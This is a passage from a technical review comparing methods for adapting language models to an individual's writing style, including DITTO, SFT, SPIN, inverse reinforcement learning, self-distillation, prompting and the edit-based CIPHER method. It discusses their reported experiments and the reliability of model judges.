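Shaikh and colleagues derive DITTO from online imitation learning, an approach that researchers had developed largely for control problems such as moving a robot. It has two parts that work against each other. One fits a reward function that scores the demonstrations above the model's current texts. The other trains the model to earn a high reward, with the usual KL penalty for straying from the reference model. Once the model has picked up the differences that the reward function found, the reward function has to find new ones. In symbols, the problem is

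$$\min_{r}\; -\mathbb{E}_{(x,\,y_w,\,y_l)\sim \mathcal{D}^{\pi}}\big[\log \sigma\big(r(x,y_w)-r(x,y_l)\big)\big] \quad\text{where } \pi \text{ maximises } \mathbb{E}_{\pi}[r] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})$$

Here $\mathcal{D}^{\pi}$ is the set of comparisons, which depends on the current model $\pi$ because the losing texts come from that model. As in the derivation of DPO, one can write the reward $r$ in terms of the best model for that reward. This substitution removes $r$ and leaves the DPO loss on $\mathcal{D}^{\pi}$, so DITTO is DPO on a dataset that changes as the model does.

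SFT can at best reproduce the demonstrations. DITTO can in theory do better than the person who wrote them. Write $R_E$ for the average reward of the demonstrations, $\hat\pi$ for the trained model, $\pi^*$ for the best possible model, and $J(\pi^*)$ for that best model's average reward minus its KL penalty. The trained model beats the demonstrations if

$$J(\pi^*) - R_E \;>\; \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\hat\pi\,\|\,\pi^*) - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\hat\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})$$

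The left side is the room for improvement, meaning how far the best possible model's average reward, after subtracting its penalty, exceeds that of the demonstrations. The right side is small when the trained model is close to the best one, and negative when it is closer to the best model than to the reference. For example, if $\beta = 0.05$ (the value used in the experiments), the demonstrations' average reward is 1.0, and $J(\pi^*)$ is 1.2, then the left side is 0.2. For a trained model at a distance of 6 from the best model and 3 from the reference, the right side is $0.05 \times (6-3) = 0.15$. This is less than 0.2, so the model beats the demonstrations, with an average reward of 1.05. If its distance from the best model is 8 instead, the right side is 0.25 and the model falls short of the demonstrations, with an average reward of 0.95.

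This inequality is correct, but it only restates the claim that the trained model's average reward is higher than the demonstrations', and nobody can check it in practice because $\pi^*$ is unknown. Shaikh and colleagues also define the demonstrator as someone whose texts earn the highest possible average reward, which no model can beat, so the result only makes sense for a fallible demonstrator. But if a user's demonstration is a short, hurried email and DITTO's model then writes a better one, the ranking in step 3 still labels the model's email as worse, and training pushes the model away from it.

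### Imitating twenty authors

The first experiment used writing by 20 people, which earlier researchers had collected to study how to identify a text's author. Ten were students who had written emails and opinion pieces on topics such as legalising marijuana, and ten were journalists who had written news articles. For each author, Shaikh and colleagues trained Mistral 7B Instruct on seven texts and tested it on two or three new prompts.

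The judge was GPT-4. It saw a real text by the author and texts from two methods, and picked the one closer to the author's. (It was right 82% of the time when it had to tell one student's text from another's.) Few-shot prompting, in the table below, means putting the author's seven texts in the prompt, while zero-shot prompting gives only the task:

| Method | Students | Journalists |
|---|---|---|
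| GPT-4, zero-shot | 31.9% | 19.4% |
| GPT-4, few-shot | 63.9% | 53.7% |
| Mistral, zero-shot | 27.3% | 18.1% |
| Mistral, few-shot | 46.9% | 40.4% |
| Mistral, SPIN | 51.6% | 62.1% |
| Mistral, SFT | 56.8% | 73.9% |
| Mistral, DITTO | 71.7% | 82.5% |

SPIN is an earlier method that also treats the model's own texts as the losing side, but it was designed for thousands of demonstrations.

Each win rate is an average over contests with the other six methods, so 71.7% is not the rate at which DITTO beat SFT. The two zero-shot methods lost most of their contests, which raised the other methods' win rates. The gap between two rows is more informative. DITTO's win rate was 15 points above SFT's for the students and 9 points above it for the journalists, or 12 on average. The abstract of the DITTO paper gives an average lead of 19 points, but that average includes weaker competitors as well as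 SFT. *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026), a review of the field, still repeats the 19-point figure.

All of DITTO's leads were statistically significant except the one over few-shot GPT-4 on the students' texts. On those texts, DITTO came first for five of the ten authors, including one tie with SFT, and few-shot prompting came first for three, or four counting Mistral's win.

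SFT's results also varied more across students, with win rates from 18% to 86%, compared with 58% to 82% for DITTO. For someone with only one set of emails and one chance to train on them, DITTO's consistency may matter more than its higher average.

### Sixteen people and their emails

Text that resembles an author's writing may not please the author, so Shaikh and colleagues also ran a study with 16 people they recruited on Twitter. Each participant named four email tasks, such as asking an adviser for feedback, and wrote two demonstrations for each of two tasks. They could start from a GPT-4 draft or ignore it. Those who used the drafts changed them a lot, with an average edit distance of 0.43 after adjusting for length.

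The participants then judged emails for the two remaining tasks without knowing which method had produced each one. The five methods were DITTO, SFT, GPT-4 without examples, GPT-4 with examples, and GPT-4 with a prompt that the participant had written and refined. Many participants were PhD students used to prompting language models, so their own prompts were a serious alternative.

| Method | Win rate | Wins out of 128 |
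|---|---|---|
| DITTO | 68.8% | 88 |
| SFT | 55.5% | 71 |
| GPT-4, few-shot | 51.6% | 66 |
| GPT-4, participant's own prompt | 46.9% | 60 |
| GPT-4, zero-shot | 27.3% | 35 |

The last column follows from the study design, in which 16 participants made 20 choices each and every method took part in 128 of the 320 comparisons.

Shaikh and colleagues report that DITTO's lead over each of the other methods is significant. The lead over SFT, 17 wins, looks the least secure. If the two methods were equally good, a simple coin-flip calculation gives a gap that large roughly one time in twenty, without correcting for the number of methods compared. Each participant also saw only one email per method for each task, so one draft that happened to be good could win four comparisons. Even so, the lead over zero-shot GPT-4 is beyond doubt.

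The participants' own prompts did slightly worse than showing GPT-4 their emails, which suggests that people find it hard to describe how they write. GPT-4's few-shot emails overused words such as "greatly", "appreciate" and "initiatives" compared with DITTO's emails.

DITTO picked up the informal style of one participant's emails but missed the lack of a greeting. GPT-4 had drafted a message to a friend about the film *Inception*, which began by hoping the friend was doing well. The participant discarded it and wrote a breathless, slangy email about *Tenet* with no greeting. Asked for an email about a new recipe, DITTO's model wrote a chatty, run-on message about lentil bolognese that sounds much more like a person, but it opened with "Hey friend! Hope you're doing well."

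### Which parts of DITTO matter

Shaikh and colleagues removed or changed one part of the method at a time and tested the result on the students' texts:

| Version | Win rate |
|---|---|
| Full DITTO | 70.1% |
| No pairs of later and earlier answers | 68.1% |
| No pairs of demonstrations and earlier answers | 63.6% |
| All model answers written at the start | 57.3% |
| Reference model updated during training | 45.8% |

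Updating the reference model hurt performance most, and the form of the DPO loss may explain why. A pair influences training less as the model comes to favor the preferred response more strongly than the reference does. Making the current model the new reference resets this, so the same seven demonstrations regain their original influence. Repeating this a few times is likely to cause overfitting, which is also the researchers' explanation. SPIN updates its reference model this way, which may be one reason it did worse.

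Writing all the answers at the start lowered the score by almost 13 points. The model then trains only against its old faults, not the ones it has developed since.

Ranking later answers above earlier ones is based on the assumption that each round improves the model. Shaikh and colleagues don't claim to have proved this, and it wasn't always true. Performance fell by 3.4% in the second round, then recovered, and by the fourth round it was 31.5% higher than in the first. After more than six rounds it fell again. (These are relative changes, so a rise from 50% to 55% counts as 10%.) During the dip, pairs that ranked second-round answers above first-round answers were wrong on average, but they probably did little harm, since they made up at most a tenth of each batch. Pairs of later and earlier answers may not help much in general, because removing all of them lowered the win rate by only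 2 points, well within the variation between authors.

Writing ten answers per prompt instead of two raised the win rate by 21% and made the results more even across authors. Writing more than ten brought no further benefit.

More demonstrations helped too, but most of the gain came from the first three. Compared with a single demonstration, two raised the win rate by 5%, three by 12% and seven by 15%. These are relative increases, so if seven demonstrations give a win rate of 70%, one would give about 61%. A user who finds writing examples tedious could reasonably stop at three.

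Which texts she picks may matter more. A language model rated how consistent each author's demonstrations were, and the ratings had a correlation of 0.42 with DITTO's advantage over few-shot prompting. The benchmark has only 20 authors, so this is weak evidence, but it fits how the method works. A user who is curt with colleagues and effusive with friends gives DITTO two styles to match at once. Shaikh and colleagues suggest sorting a large collection of texts by style and training on each group separately.

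### Four emails or 500 choices

To compare demonstrations with ordinary preference feedback, one of the researchers wrote four emails and chose the draft they preferred in each of 500 pairs written by Mistral 7B. The emails were about an ice cream outing and a cancelled seminar, and those about the outing were full of capitals and jokes.

DPO on the 500 choices did no better than DITTO on the four emails. In a second attempt, the drafts came from a model already fine-tuned on the four emails. DPO then worked better, but even with 500 choices it didn't quite match DITTO.

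The first failure fits Jeon and colleagues' point that a comparison is informative only about features that differ between the options. If Mistral's drafts never include an outburst like "EYE SCREAM", choosing between them can't reveal that the researcher would write one, however many comparisons are made. A demonstration can reveal this because it can contain text the model would never have written itself.

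However, the test involved one person, who had helped develop the method, and only 20 pairs of texts. The model that wrote the drafts also stayed fixed while the researcher made all the choices. DITTO lost almost 13 points when its samples came only from the start of training, so a fairer comparison would involve training the rival model on the first 50 choices, generating new drafts with it, and having the researcher choose again. The number of examples also doesn't measure effort, since writing four emails takes longer than making four choices, though surely less time than making 500.

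### DITTO and newer models

Shaikh and colleagues tested DITTO on one model, Mistral 7B, and compared it with a 2023 version of GPT-4. Both models are long out of date. Cho, Sharma and colleagues (2025) came closest to retesting it on the same benchmark, in *Tuning-Free Personalized Alignment via Trial-Error-Explain In-Context Learning*. Cho had also worked on DITTO. Their method, TICL, moves DITTO's loop into the prompt and leaves the model's weights unchanged. The model writes a draft, compares it with the user's text and explains how the styles differ. The draft and explanation then go into the prompt as an example of what to avoid.

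Cho and colleagues kept DITTO on Mistral 7B and ran the prompting methods on GPT-4o and Claude 3 Sonnet. GPT-4o judged which text was closer in style to the author's other writing. The columns give win rates against DITTO and against the author's real text:

| | Against DITTO: students | Against DITTO: journalists | Against author: students | Against author: journalists |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DITTO | – | – | 25.0% | 10.0% |
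| GPT-4o, few-shot | 42.5% | 76.5% | 21.0% | 25.5% |
| GPT-4o, TICL | 53.0% | 82.5% | 31.0% | 28.0% |
| Claude 3 Sonnet, few-shot | 74.0% | 86.5% | 43.5% | 53.5% |
| Claude 3 Sonnet, TICL | 79.5% | 91.5% | 54.5% | 57.0% |

Pasting examples into a prompt for Claude 3 Sonnet beat DITTO about three quarters of the time on the students' texts, and more often on the journalists'. In the original experiments, few-shot GPT-4 had lost clearly to DITTO on the journalists' texts. Changes to the test may explain part of the reversal. The judge was different, the prompts now told the model to attend to style, and Cho and colleagues kept only the ten authors in each group whom the judge could identify most reliably. They also suspect that Claude was trained on some of the news articles, since it beat DITTO on them 54% of the time with no examples. The students' texts are therefore the better guide, and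 on those GPT-4o matched DITTO only with TICL.

These results show that a better model can make up for a lack of training. They don't show that prompting is a better method than DITTO, because the prompted models were far more capable than Mistral 7B. Prompting can't replace training for small models. When Cho and colleagues tried TICL on Mistral 7B and GPT-4o mini, the models kept writing in the style of the bad examples.

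For a user with access to a strong model, prompting is also easier. DITTO took 15 minutes to train on seven demonstrations, compared with 2 minutes for SFT, and every user needs their own set of trained weights. The training also damaged other abilities. A model trained for one author solved 13% of a set of programming problems, down from 31%, and DITTO models sometimes replied that they had no idea how to write code. Shaikh and colleagues restored the score to 31% by storing the changes in a separate set of weights and using the original model to choose, for each request, whether to apply them.

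Liang, Orel and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Cultural Behaviors in Arabic Language Models via Preferences*, tested a somewhat newer small model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, on manners rather than personal style. They trained it on 10 to 100 examples of appropriate behaviour in Arab countries, such as rising to greet an elder in Kuwait, then gave it multiple-choice questions about what is appropriate where. DITTO and SFT both did better than DPO, and all three improved on the untrained model. The original paper's main finding was that DITTO beat SFT, but Liang and colleagues don't report that result.

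Their test could hardly have shown a difference between the two. Even the best training run on the full data, with thousands of examples, raised accuracy only from 63.3% to 68.6% in English and from 57.6% to 58.7% in Arabic. The questions also have right answers, and a language model worded the training examples, so there was no individual voice to imitate. Larger models such as Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-5.4 scored 75% to 81% in English without any training on the data.

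Neither study compared how well DITTO and SFT imitate a person's writing when used to train the same newer model, so DITTO's 12-point advantage over SFT has been shown only for Mistral 7B.

### When the model writes as well as the user

The advantage may not carry over unchanged, because DITTO assumes that the user's text beats everything the model writes. Its theory needs this only on average, and Shaikh and colleagues acknowledge that individual pairs can be in the wrong order. A weak model will produce few such pairs. In Cho's test, the author's real text beat the finished DITTO model's text 75% of the time for students and 90% for journalists, so most of the labels would have been right.

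With Claude 3 Sonnet and a few examples in the prompt, the author's text won only 56.5% and 46.5% of the time. If DITTO started from a model that good, ranking the author's text above the model's would be little better than chance, at least by this judge's ratings. A user may well notice differences that a judge of style misses, such as a promise she would never make to a client. But when the two texts are equally good, training the model to prefer one adds only noise. TICL leaves out any draft that the model rates as highly as the user's own text, and a similar check would be easy to add to DITTO.

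A model's drafts may also be the wrong thing to contrast with a person's writing. They lack her style, but they also sound like a language model, so training could lower the loss a good deal just by making the model sound less like a machine, without making it sound like her. Another person's emails would differ from hers mainly in individual style.

 

*Gradient-Aligned Pair Selection for Personalized Preference Optimization* (2026) offers some evidence for this from Amazon book reviews. The experiment used ordinary DPO to train a model to write like a given reviewer, with either model-written reviews or other customers' real reviews as the rejected texts. On ROUGE-1, which measures how many words the output shares with the reviewer's real text, rejecting real reviews gave 0.360, rejecting model-written ones gave 0.332, and a baseline that used neither gave 0.308. On ROUGE-L, which also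 takes word order into account, real reviews gave 0.152, but model-written ones gave 0.135, slightly below the baseline's 0.138. Shared words are a crude measure of style, and the experiment didn't include DITTO's repeated sampling. Using other people's texts also gives up an advantage of DITTO, which needs only the user's own writing.

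## Other ways to learn from demonstrations, and tests of imitation

DITTO is one way to learn from demonstrations such as the email "Hi Sam, I need the draft by five, thanks". The table lists the main alternatives and the number of demonstrations researchers have typically used for each.

| Method | What it does with the email | Demonstrations |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) | Makes the email itself more probable | Seven texts to an author's complete works |
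| SPIN | Trains the model to tell the email from its own drafts | 50,000 |
| Inverse reinforcement learning | Looks for a reward that would explain why she wrote it | 500 to 4,000 |
| On-policy self-distillation | Shows it to a second copy of the model, which corrects the first copy's drafts | One per training question |
| Few-shot prompting | Puts it in the prompt and leaves the model's weights alone | 5 to 20 |

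### Telling demonstrations from drafts

At some point, more SFT on the same demonstrations stops helping. Chen, Deng and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Play Fine-Tuning Converts Weak Language Models to Strong Language Models*, start from there. In their method, SPIN, the fine-tuned model answers every prompt in the training data, and the next version of the model learns to tell the demonstrations from those answers. That version then writes the answers for the following round. The loss is the DPO loss, with the demonstration as the preferred text and the model's own answer as the rejected one. The reference is the model from the previous round, $\pi_t$, so unlike in DITTO it changes every round. Chen and colleagues show that, with unlimited data, each round produces

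$$\pi_{t+1}(y \mid x) \propto \pi_t(y \mid x)\left(\frac{p_{\text{data}}(y \mid x)}{\pi_t(y \mid x)}\right)^{1/\beta}$$

where $p_{\text{data}}$ is the distribution of the demonstrations. Suppose a user leaves out the greeting in 90% of her emails, while the model does so in 30%. With $\beta = 2$, the model reaches 66% after one round, 81% after two and 86% after three, and it levels off at 90%. SPIN therefore can't do better than the demonstrations, a ceiling that Chen and colleagues acknowledge.

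With 50,000 prompts, SPIN raised a 7-billion-parameter model's average score on six benchmarks from 58.14 to 63.16, while further passes of SFT over the original data added less than a point. SPIN also did as well as DPO training that used about 62,000 comparisons judged by GPT-4. OpenAI's models wrote the demonstration dialogues, although Chen and colleagues describe them as human-annotated, so the experiment mostly taught a small model to answer more like ChatGPT. The method is also a poor fit for one person's emails, since it did worse than plain SFT in Shaikh and colleagues' tests with seven texts per author.

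### Inferring a reward

Unlike SPIN and DITTO, inverse reinforcement learning fits an explicit reward function that gives high scores to the demonstrations, here the user's emails. The model can then train on that reward, or write several drafts and keep the highest-scoring one.

One way to get such a reward is to train a classifier to separate demonstrations from the model's own texts. But the classifier may learn to recognize where a text came from instead of how good it is. Sun and van der Schaar (2024), in *Inverse-RLignment*, tried to avoid this by comparing texts the model wrote before SFT with texts it wrote after.

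Wiliński, Liu and Nagpal (2026), in *Inverse RL Helps Align AI by Imitating Humans*, instead limit what the classifier can see. Their method, PARED, reduces each text to eight numbers: its length, a helpfulness score and a harmlessness score from another language model, and five numbers for its mix of topics. If $\phi(x,y)$ stands for these numbers and $D$ for the classifier's estimate of the probability that the text is a demonstration, the reward is

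$$r(x,y) = \log D\big(\phi(x,y)\big)$$

A text that looks 80% likely to be a demonstration gets a reward of −0.2, and one that looks 10% likely gets −2.3. The language model trains on this reward with the usual KL penalty, and PARED regularly refits the classifier on the model's latest texts.

In the main experiment, GPT-5.1 wrote 4,000 demonstrations, half for adults and half for children. A model judge then compared each trained version of Qwen2.5-3B with the original. SFT won 79.0% of the decided comparisons. DPO after SFT won 82.0% and PARED after SFT won 85.8%, though their confidence intervals overlap. With 500 demonstrations, SFT won 57.9% and PARED after SFT won 65.5%.

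On a second model, Gemma 3 4B, PARED improved on SFT, from 50.1% to 61.8%. But rewarding the average of the helpfulness and harmlessness scores, without a classifier, reached 75.9%. On Qwen, that simpler method did worse than SFT alone, so it's unclear when the classifier is worth using.

Refitting the classifier mattered a great deal because the first classifier had learned that longer texts look more like demonstrations. When Wiliński and colleagues left it unchanged, the average answer grew from 574 to 1,480 tokens, compared with 532 for the demonstrations, and the win rate fell to 58.1%. Removing length from the eight numbers solved the problem almost as well, giving a win rate of 83.7% with an unchanged classifier and 84.6% with refitting. It also raised the win rate of a model that had skipped SFT from 72.1% to 84.6%.

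This reward can't capture an individual's voice because none of its eight numbers describes greetings, slang or sentence rhythm. Someone would first have to choose features that describe a voice, which is much of the difficulty with style. Although the paper's title refers to imitating humans, its demonstrations also came from a language model.

### The demonstration as a hint

Shenfeld, Damani and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Distillation Enables Continual Learning*, do without a classifier. They use two copies of one model. The student sees only the request, while the teacher sees the request and a demonstration, with an instruction to write a response of its own. The student writes an answer, and training moves the student's probabilities for each token towards the teacher's. With $c$ for the demonstration, the objective is to minimise

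$$\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x)\,\|\,\pi(\cdot \mid x, c)\big)$$

In practice, the KL divergence in the opposite direction worked better. The student trains on texts it generates itself, which researchers call on-policy training, so the teacher can correct the mistakes the student actually makes.

Shenfeld and colleagues show that this amounts to inverse reinforcement learning with the reward

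$$r(x,y,c) = \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x, c)}{\pi(y \mid x)}$$

Suppose the student starts an email with "Hi" 10% of the time and "Dear" 30% of the time. Given the user's email, the teacher assigns 60% to "Hi" and 3% to "Dear". The reward is $\log 6 \approx 1.8$ for "Hi" and $\log 0.1 \approx -2.3$ for "Dear". *A Survey of On-Policy Distillation for Large Language Models* (2026) describes a family of such methods, in which the teacher may instead receive a worked solution or feedback on the student's attempt.

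In one test, Shenfeld and colleagues used their method to teach Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct about natural disasters that happened after its training data ended. The model then answered 89% of direct questions fully correctly, compared with 80% after SFT. On indirect questions, such as which countries had needed humanitarian aid, the figures were 98% and 80%. The method also damaged the model's other abilities less than SFT did, which could help avoid the kind of harm DITTO did to programming, but it took about four times as long.

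A small model makes a poor teacher in self-distillation because it can't make much use of an example in its prompt. On science questions, self-distillation did worse than SFT with a 3-billion-parameter model, but beat it by four points with 7 billion parameters and by seven points with 14 billion. The student also picked up phrases that only made sense for the teacher, such as "Based on the text...", until the researchers left the first few tokens out of the loss.

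Shenfeld and colleagues tested self-distillation on skills and facts rather than writing style, and there is reason to doubt it would work as well for style. The student can learn only what the teacher does when its prompt includes a demonstration. If a model writes a bland email even after reading the user's own, self-distillation will train it to write bland emails when its prompt has no demonstration. The researchers also found it hard to teach a model a fundamentally different way of writing, such as reasoning step by step before answering.

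A user also won't have a demonstration for every request. A variant in *Privileged Solutions or Context-Induced Teacher Behavior?* (2026) gives the teacher a solved example from a different problem. For emails, this would allow training on requests the user has never answered, using her old emails as the examples.

### Five samples from an everyday writer

How well a model imitates someone from a few examples in its prompt therefore matters for self-distillation as well as for prompting. Wang, Tripto and colleagues (2025), in *Catch Me If You Can?*, tested this on news articles, work emails, Reddit posts and blogs by 400 people. They gave six models, including GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3, five samples of a person's writing and a summary of another text by the same person, and asked them to write that text in the person's style.

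Software did the judging. One test used classifiers trained to name the author of a text from among the 50 to 150 people in the same category, and counted a success if the right person was among the first five guesses. The table gives the success rates for Gemini 2.0 Flash:

| | News | Emails | Reddit | Blogs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model, no samples | 87.7% | 28.9% | 19.1% | 19.6% |
| Model, five samples | 92.2% | 59.6% | 35.6% | 44.3% |
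| Author's own text | 94.9% | 79.8% | 89.7% | 95.5% |

The first row shows how much the summary alone reveals about the author. Journalists tend to cover their own beats, so a classifier can often recognise them by topic, and the high scores for news are weak evidence about style. The five samples closed about 60% of the gap between a generic text and the author's own for emails, about a third for blogs, and less than a quarter for Reddit posts.

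A second test checked whether the imitation and the original had the same author. It accepted 96% of the emails GPT-4o wrote with samples, but it also accepted 85% of those written without any. It accepted only 19% of the blog posts GPT-4o wrote with samples.

Giving the models ten samples instead of two made little difference, but the choice of samples mattered more. When Wang and colleagues picked samples on the same topic as the new email, the right author was among the first five guesses 36% of the time, compared with 69% for random samples. They suggest that texts on one topic show too little of a person's range. Many personalised systems look up the user's most similar past texts, so this result is worth following up with human readers.

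### A novelist's complete works

Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon (2025) obtained a much stronger result with much more text in *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books*. They asked 28 writers from leading US creative writing programmes to imitate 50 celebrated authors, including Margaret Atwood and Han Kang, in excerpts of up to 450 words. GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro got the same instructions as the writers, with 20 excerpts by the author, a description of the author's style and an outline of what to write.

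The researchers also fine-tuned GPT-4o on the complete works of each of 30 living authors. They cut the books into short passages, had GPT-4o describe what happens in each one, and trained the model to reproduce the passage from its description. This is ordinary SFT, and the same method would turn a folder of sent emails into training data.

The 28 writers and 516 college-educated readers then compared the models' excerpts with the human imitations, without knowing which was which. For style, they also saw a passage by the real author. The table shows how often they chose the model's text:

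| | Writers: style | Writers: quality | General readers: style | General readers: quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompted models | 29% | 27% | 51% | 57% |
| Fine-tuned GPT-4o | 74% | 58% | 80% | 70% |

The paper's headline figures look more dramatic because they are odds ratios. The writers' 74%, for example, appears as 8.16. That number divides the odds of choosing the model's text by the odds of choosing the human's. In a choice between two texts, one is the inverse of the other, so the ratio is the square of the ordinary odds, which here are about 2.9 to 1. (The first row of the table comes from converting the published ratios in the same way.)

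Each fine-tuned model contributed only one excerpt, so the second row is based on 30 machine-written texts, however many people read them. But the result doesn't depend on a few unusually successful excerpts, because readers chose the fine-tuned model's style more than half the time for 29 of the 30 authors.

The fine-tuned models also faced an easier comparison than Wang's. They were compared with imitations by trained writers, so a win means that a model imitated Atwood better than a trained writer did, not that readers would mistake the result for Atwood's own writing. Some of the improvement came from no longer writing like a chatbot. Pangram, a program that detects machine-written text, flagged 97% of the excerpts from prompted models and 3% of those from fine-tuned models.

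### Why the two studies disagree

The two papers disagree less than their titles suggest. Both found that prompting alone imitates style poorly, at least as judged by trained writers in one study and authorship classifiers in the other. Chakrabarty and colleagues succeeded with fine-tuning, which used far more text. The five emails in Wang's study come to roughly 1,500 words, while even the author with the least text in the fine-tuning study had about 0.9 million tokens, judging by the reported training costs.

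Within the range tested, more text didn't lead to better imitation. The range starts at several books, so the finding may not hold for seven emails. It suggests that SFT is enough for someone with a very large body of writing, and that the more elaborate methods matter mainly for everyone else. A long career of sent emails might come close to a novelist's output, but Chakrabarty and colleagues didn't test emails, and a person's messages to her boss, her bank and her sister vary more than most novelists' prose.

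The two studies also used different models. GPT-4o's training data before fine-tuning probably included some information about Atwood's writing, but it did not include most people's emails. Companies have since replaced the models in both studies, some of them several times. Newer models may well imitate better from a few samples, but that needs testing on ordinary people's writing.

### Whether a model can judge style

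Much of the evidence on demonstrations, including the main results for DITTO and PARED, comes from model judges. Shaikh and colleagues checked their GPT-4 judge against known authorship. It told two students apart 82% of the time and picked a student's real text over one written by GPT-4 98.8% of the time. They take the second result as evidence that the judge wasn't overly biased towards its own writing.

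This is some evidence, but the comparison was easy. GPT-4's text came from a bare prompt with no samples, and a judge can reject such a text for sounding like a chatbot without knowing anything about the student. In the experiments, the judge compared two imitations, which is much harder. Neither check measured whether the judge agrees with readers.

Shaikh and colleagues' own user study comes closest to such a check. GPT-4 and the human participants both ranked DITTO first and zero-shot GPT-4 near the bottom, but they differed on the methods in between. On the students' texts, the GPT-4 judge placed few-shot GPT-4 seven points above SFT, while the participants placed it four points below. If GPT-4 favoured its own writing, that would produce this pattern, but so could chance, since they judged different texts and the participants' gap amounted to five choices.

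Shaikh and colleagues cite earlier studies that found such a bias, and they avoided the Turbo versions of GPT-4 because those favoured their own output more. The bias is reassuring for DITTO's comparison with GPT-4, because it would have worked against DITTO, which ran on Mistral. It also can't be overwhelming in every judge, because GPT-4o rated Claude's imitations well above its own in Cho and colleagues' tests.

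PARED's results warrant more caution because one Google model scored helpfulness and harmlessness during training and another judged the final answers, so both may favor qualities that people don't. Wiliński and colleagues concede that part of the gain may come from the judge favoring a certain style or length.

How well a judge agrees with people also depends on which people are asked. On the prompted excerpts, Chakrabarty's trained writers agreed moderately with one another about style (a kappa of 0.58), while general readers barely agreed (0.10). The writers mostly rejected the models' style and the general readers were evenly split, so no judge could have matched both groups.

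An automatic measure can also stop working when the method changes. On the prompted excerpts, Pangram's score predicted the writers' taste well. A text it scored as certainly machine-written had about a sixth of the odds of winning on style that a text it scored as human had. After fine-tuning, this penalty largely disappeared. Someone who validated the detector on prompted text and then used it to compare fine-tuned models would have learned very little about which models' style the writers preferred.

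## Inferring a user's preferences from edits without retraining

Gao and colleagues infer a user's preferences from her edits without changing the model's weights. Each time she edits a draft, a language model describes in a short phrase what she seems to want, and the phrase goes into the prompt the next time she asks for something similar. She can read these phrases, unlike what a model trained on her emails would store in its weights.

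Their name for the setting is PRELUDE (Preference Learning from User's Direct Edits). In round $t$, the user supplies a context $x_t$, such as notes for an email. The assistant infers a description $f_t$ of her preference from earlier rounds and uses it to write a draft $y_t$. She turns the draft into $y'_t$, guided by a latent preference $f_t^*$ that the assistant never sees. The aim is to keep the total edit cost over $T$ rounds low:

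$$\sum_{t=1}^{T} \Delta_{\text{edit}}(y_t, y'_t)$$

Here $\Delta_{\text{edit}}$ is the Levenshtein distance in tokens. There is no separate training phase, so bad early drafts count towards the total. The latent preference may also depend on the context, since a person can want an informal email to her sister and a formal one to her manager.

CIPHER is their method for this setting. Each round has six steps:

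1. Turn the new context into an embedding and find the $k$ past contexts whose embeddings point in the most similar direction.
2. Take the descriptions stored with those contexts. If there are several, ask the language model to merge them into one short phrase that keeps what most of them share.
3. Write the draft, with the phrase in the prompt.
4. Compare the draft with the user's edited version and compute the edit cost.
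5. If the cost is above a threshold $\delta$, ask the language model to explain the edit as a general preference about style and formatting. Otherwise, keep the phrase from step 2.
6. Store the phrase together with the embedding of the context.

Without the threshold, the model would have to explain an "edit" even when the user left the draft unchanged, and it would infer that she has no preferences when in fact the draft already met them.

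### One email over two rounds

Suppose a user gives the assistant notes for an email asking Sam for his draft. CIPHER's history is empty, so the assistant writes in its default style: "Dear Sam, I hope you are well. Could you please send me the draft? Kind regards". She changes this to "Hi Sam, send me the draft by five. Thanks". The edit distance is 12, counted in words. If the threshold is 5, this edit is large enough to trigger an explanation, and the model writes "informal, brief, no pleasantries". CIPHER stores this phrase with the embedding of her notes.

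The next day she needs a logo file from Priya. The closest past context is the request to Sam, so CIPHER adds the stored phrase to the prompt, and the assistant writes "Hi Priya, send me the logo file please. Thanks". She deletes "please". The edit distance of 1 is below the threshold, so CIPHER stores a second copy of the old phrase with the new context.

The description leaves out "by five" because the prompt asks only for generic preferences about style and formatting. This filter is an advantage over SFT and DPO. But CIPHER also ignores small edits, so her dislike of "please" disappears in the second round. And if she had been too busy to fix a mediocre draft, CIPHER would have stored the phrase used to generate it as a success.

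### Why the weights stay frozen

Gao and colleagues give three main reasons for not training the model. The first is cost, since a company with millions of users would need to fine-tune millions of versions. Training only a small set of added weights for each user would reduce this cost but not eliminate it.

The second is safety. Developers test a model extensively before release, but the results may no longer hold after someone fine-tunes it. Gao and colleagues also worry that fine-tuning may make a model worse at other tasks, as DITTO did. A bad description in the prompt can also make a frozen model's output worse, but deleting the description is much easier than undoing a training run.

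The third is that the user can read a description such as "informal, brief, no pleasantries" and correct it, for example if the model has inferred a general preference from edits she made in a hurry. The experiments didn't test this, as no user corrected a description.

Where a company can afford to train, it can also fine-tune directly on the edits, as Misra and colleagues do.

### Two hundred rounds with a simulated user

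The experiments covered two tasks, summarising documents and writing emails from notes, with 200 rounds each. GPT-4 played both the assistant and the user. The documents came from five sources for summaries and four for emails, and the simulated user had a different hidden preference for each source. It wanted Wikipedia pages as brief bullet points, news articles as playful stories for young children, and paper abstracts as tweets with emojis. The assistant didn't know which source a document came from.

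Gao and colleagues used GPT-4 to simulate the user. They first asked it whether the draft suited the hidden preference, and had it edit the draft only if the answer was no. Without the first step, GPT-4 edited every draft, even those that already satisfied the preference.

The table shows the total edit cost in tokens, averaged over three runs:

| Method | Summaries | Emails |
|---|---|---|
| No learning | 48,269 | 31,103 |
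| One preference for everything, from the first five edits | 65,218 | 24,562 |
| One preference for everything, from all past edits | 57,915 | 26,852 |
| Five similar past edits pasted into the prompt | 38,560 | 32,405 |
| CIPHER, five descriptions, MPNET | 32,974 | 10,058 |
| CIPHER, five descriptions, BERT | 35,811 | 8,391 |
| True preference given to the assistant (oracle) | 6,573 | 1,851 |

MPNET and BERT are two older, small language models that supplied the embeddings.

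Gao and colleagues report that CIPHER cut the edit cost by 31% for summaries and 73% for emails. These figures come from different versions of the method, each the best on one task. Choosing a single version beforehand would have given reductions of 32% and 68% with MPNET, or 26% and 73% with BERT. These are still large improvements, but with only three runs it is unclear which version is better.

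CIPHER closed much more of the gap to the oracle for emails than for summaries. The average edit to an email fell from 156 tokens to 42, compared with 9 for the oracle. For summaries, it fell from 241 to 165, compared with 33 for the oracle.

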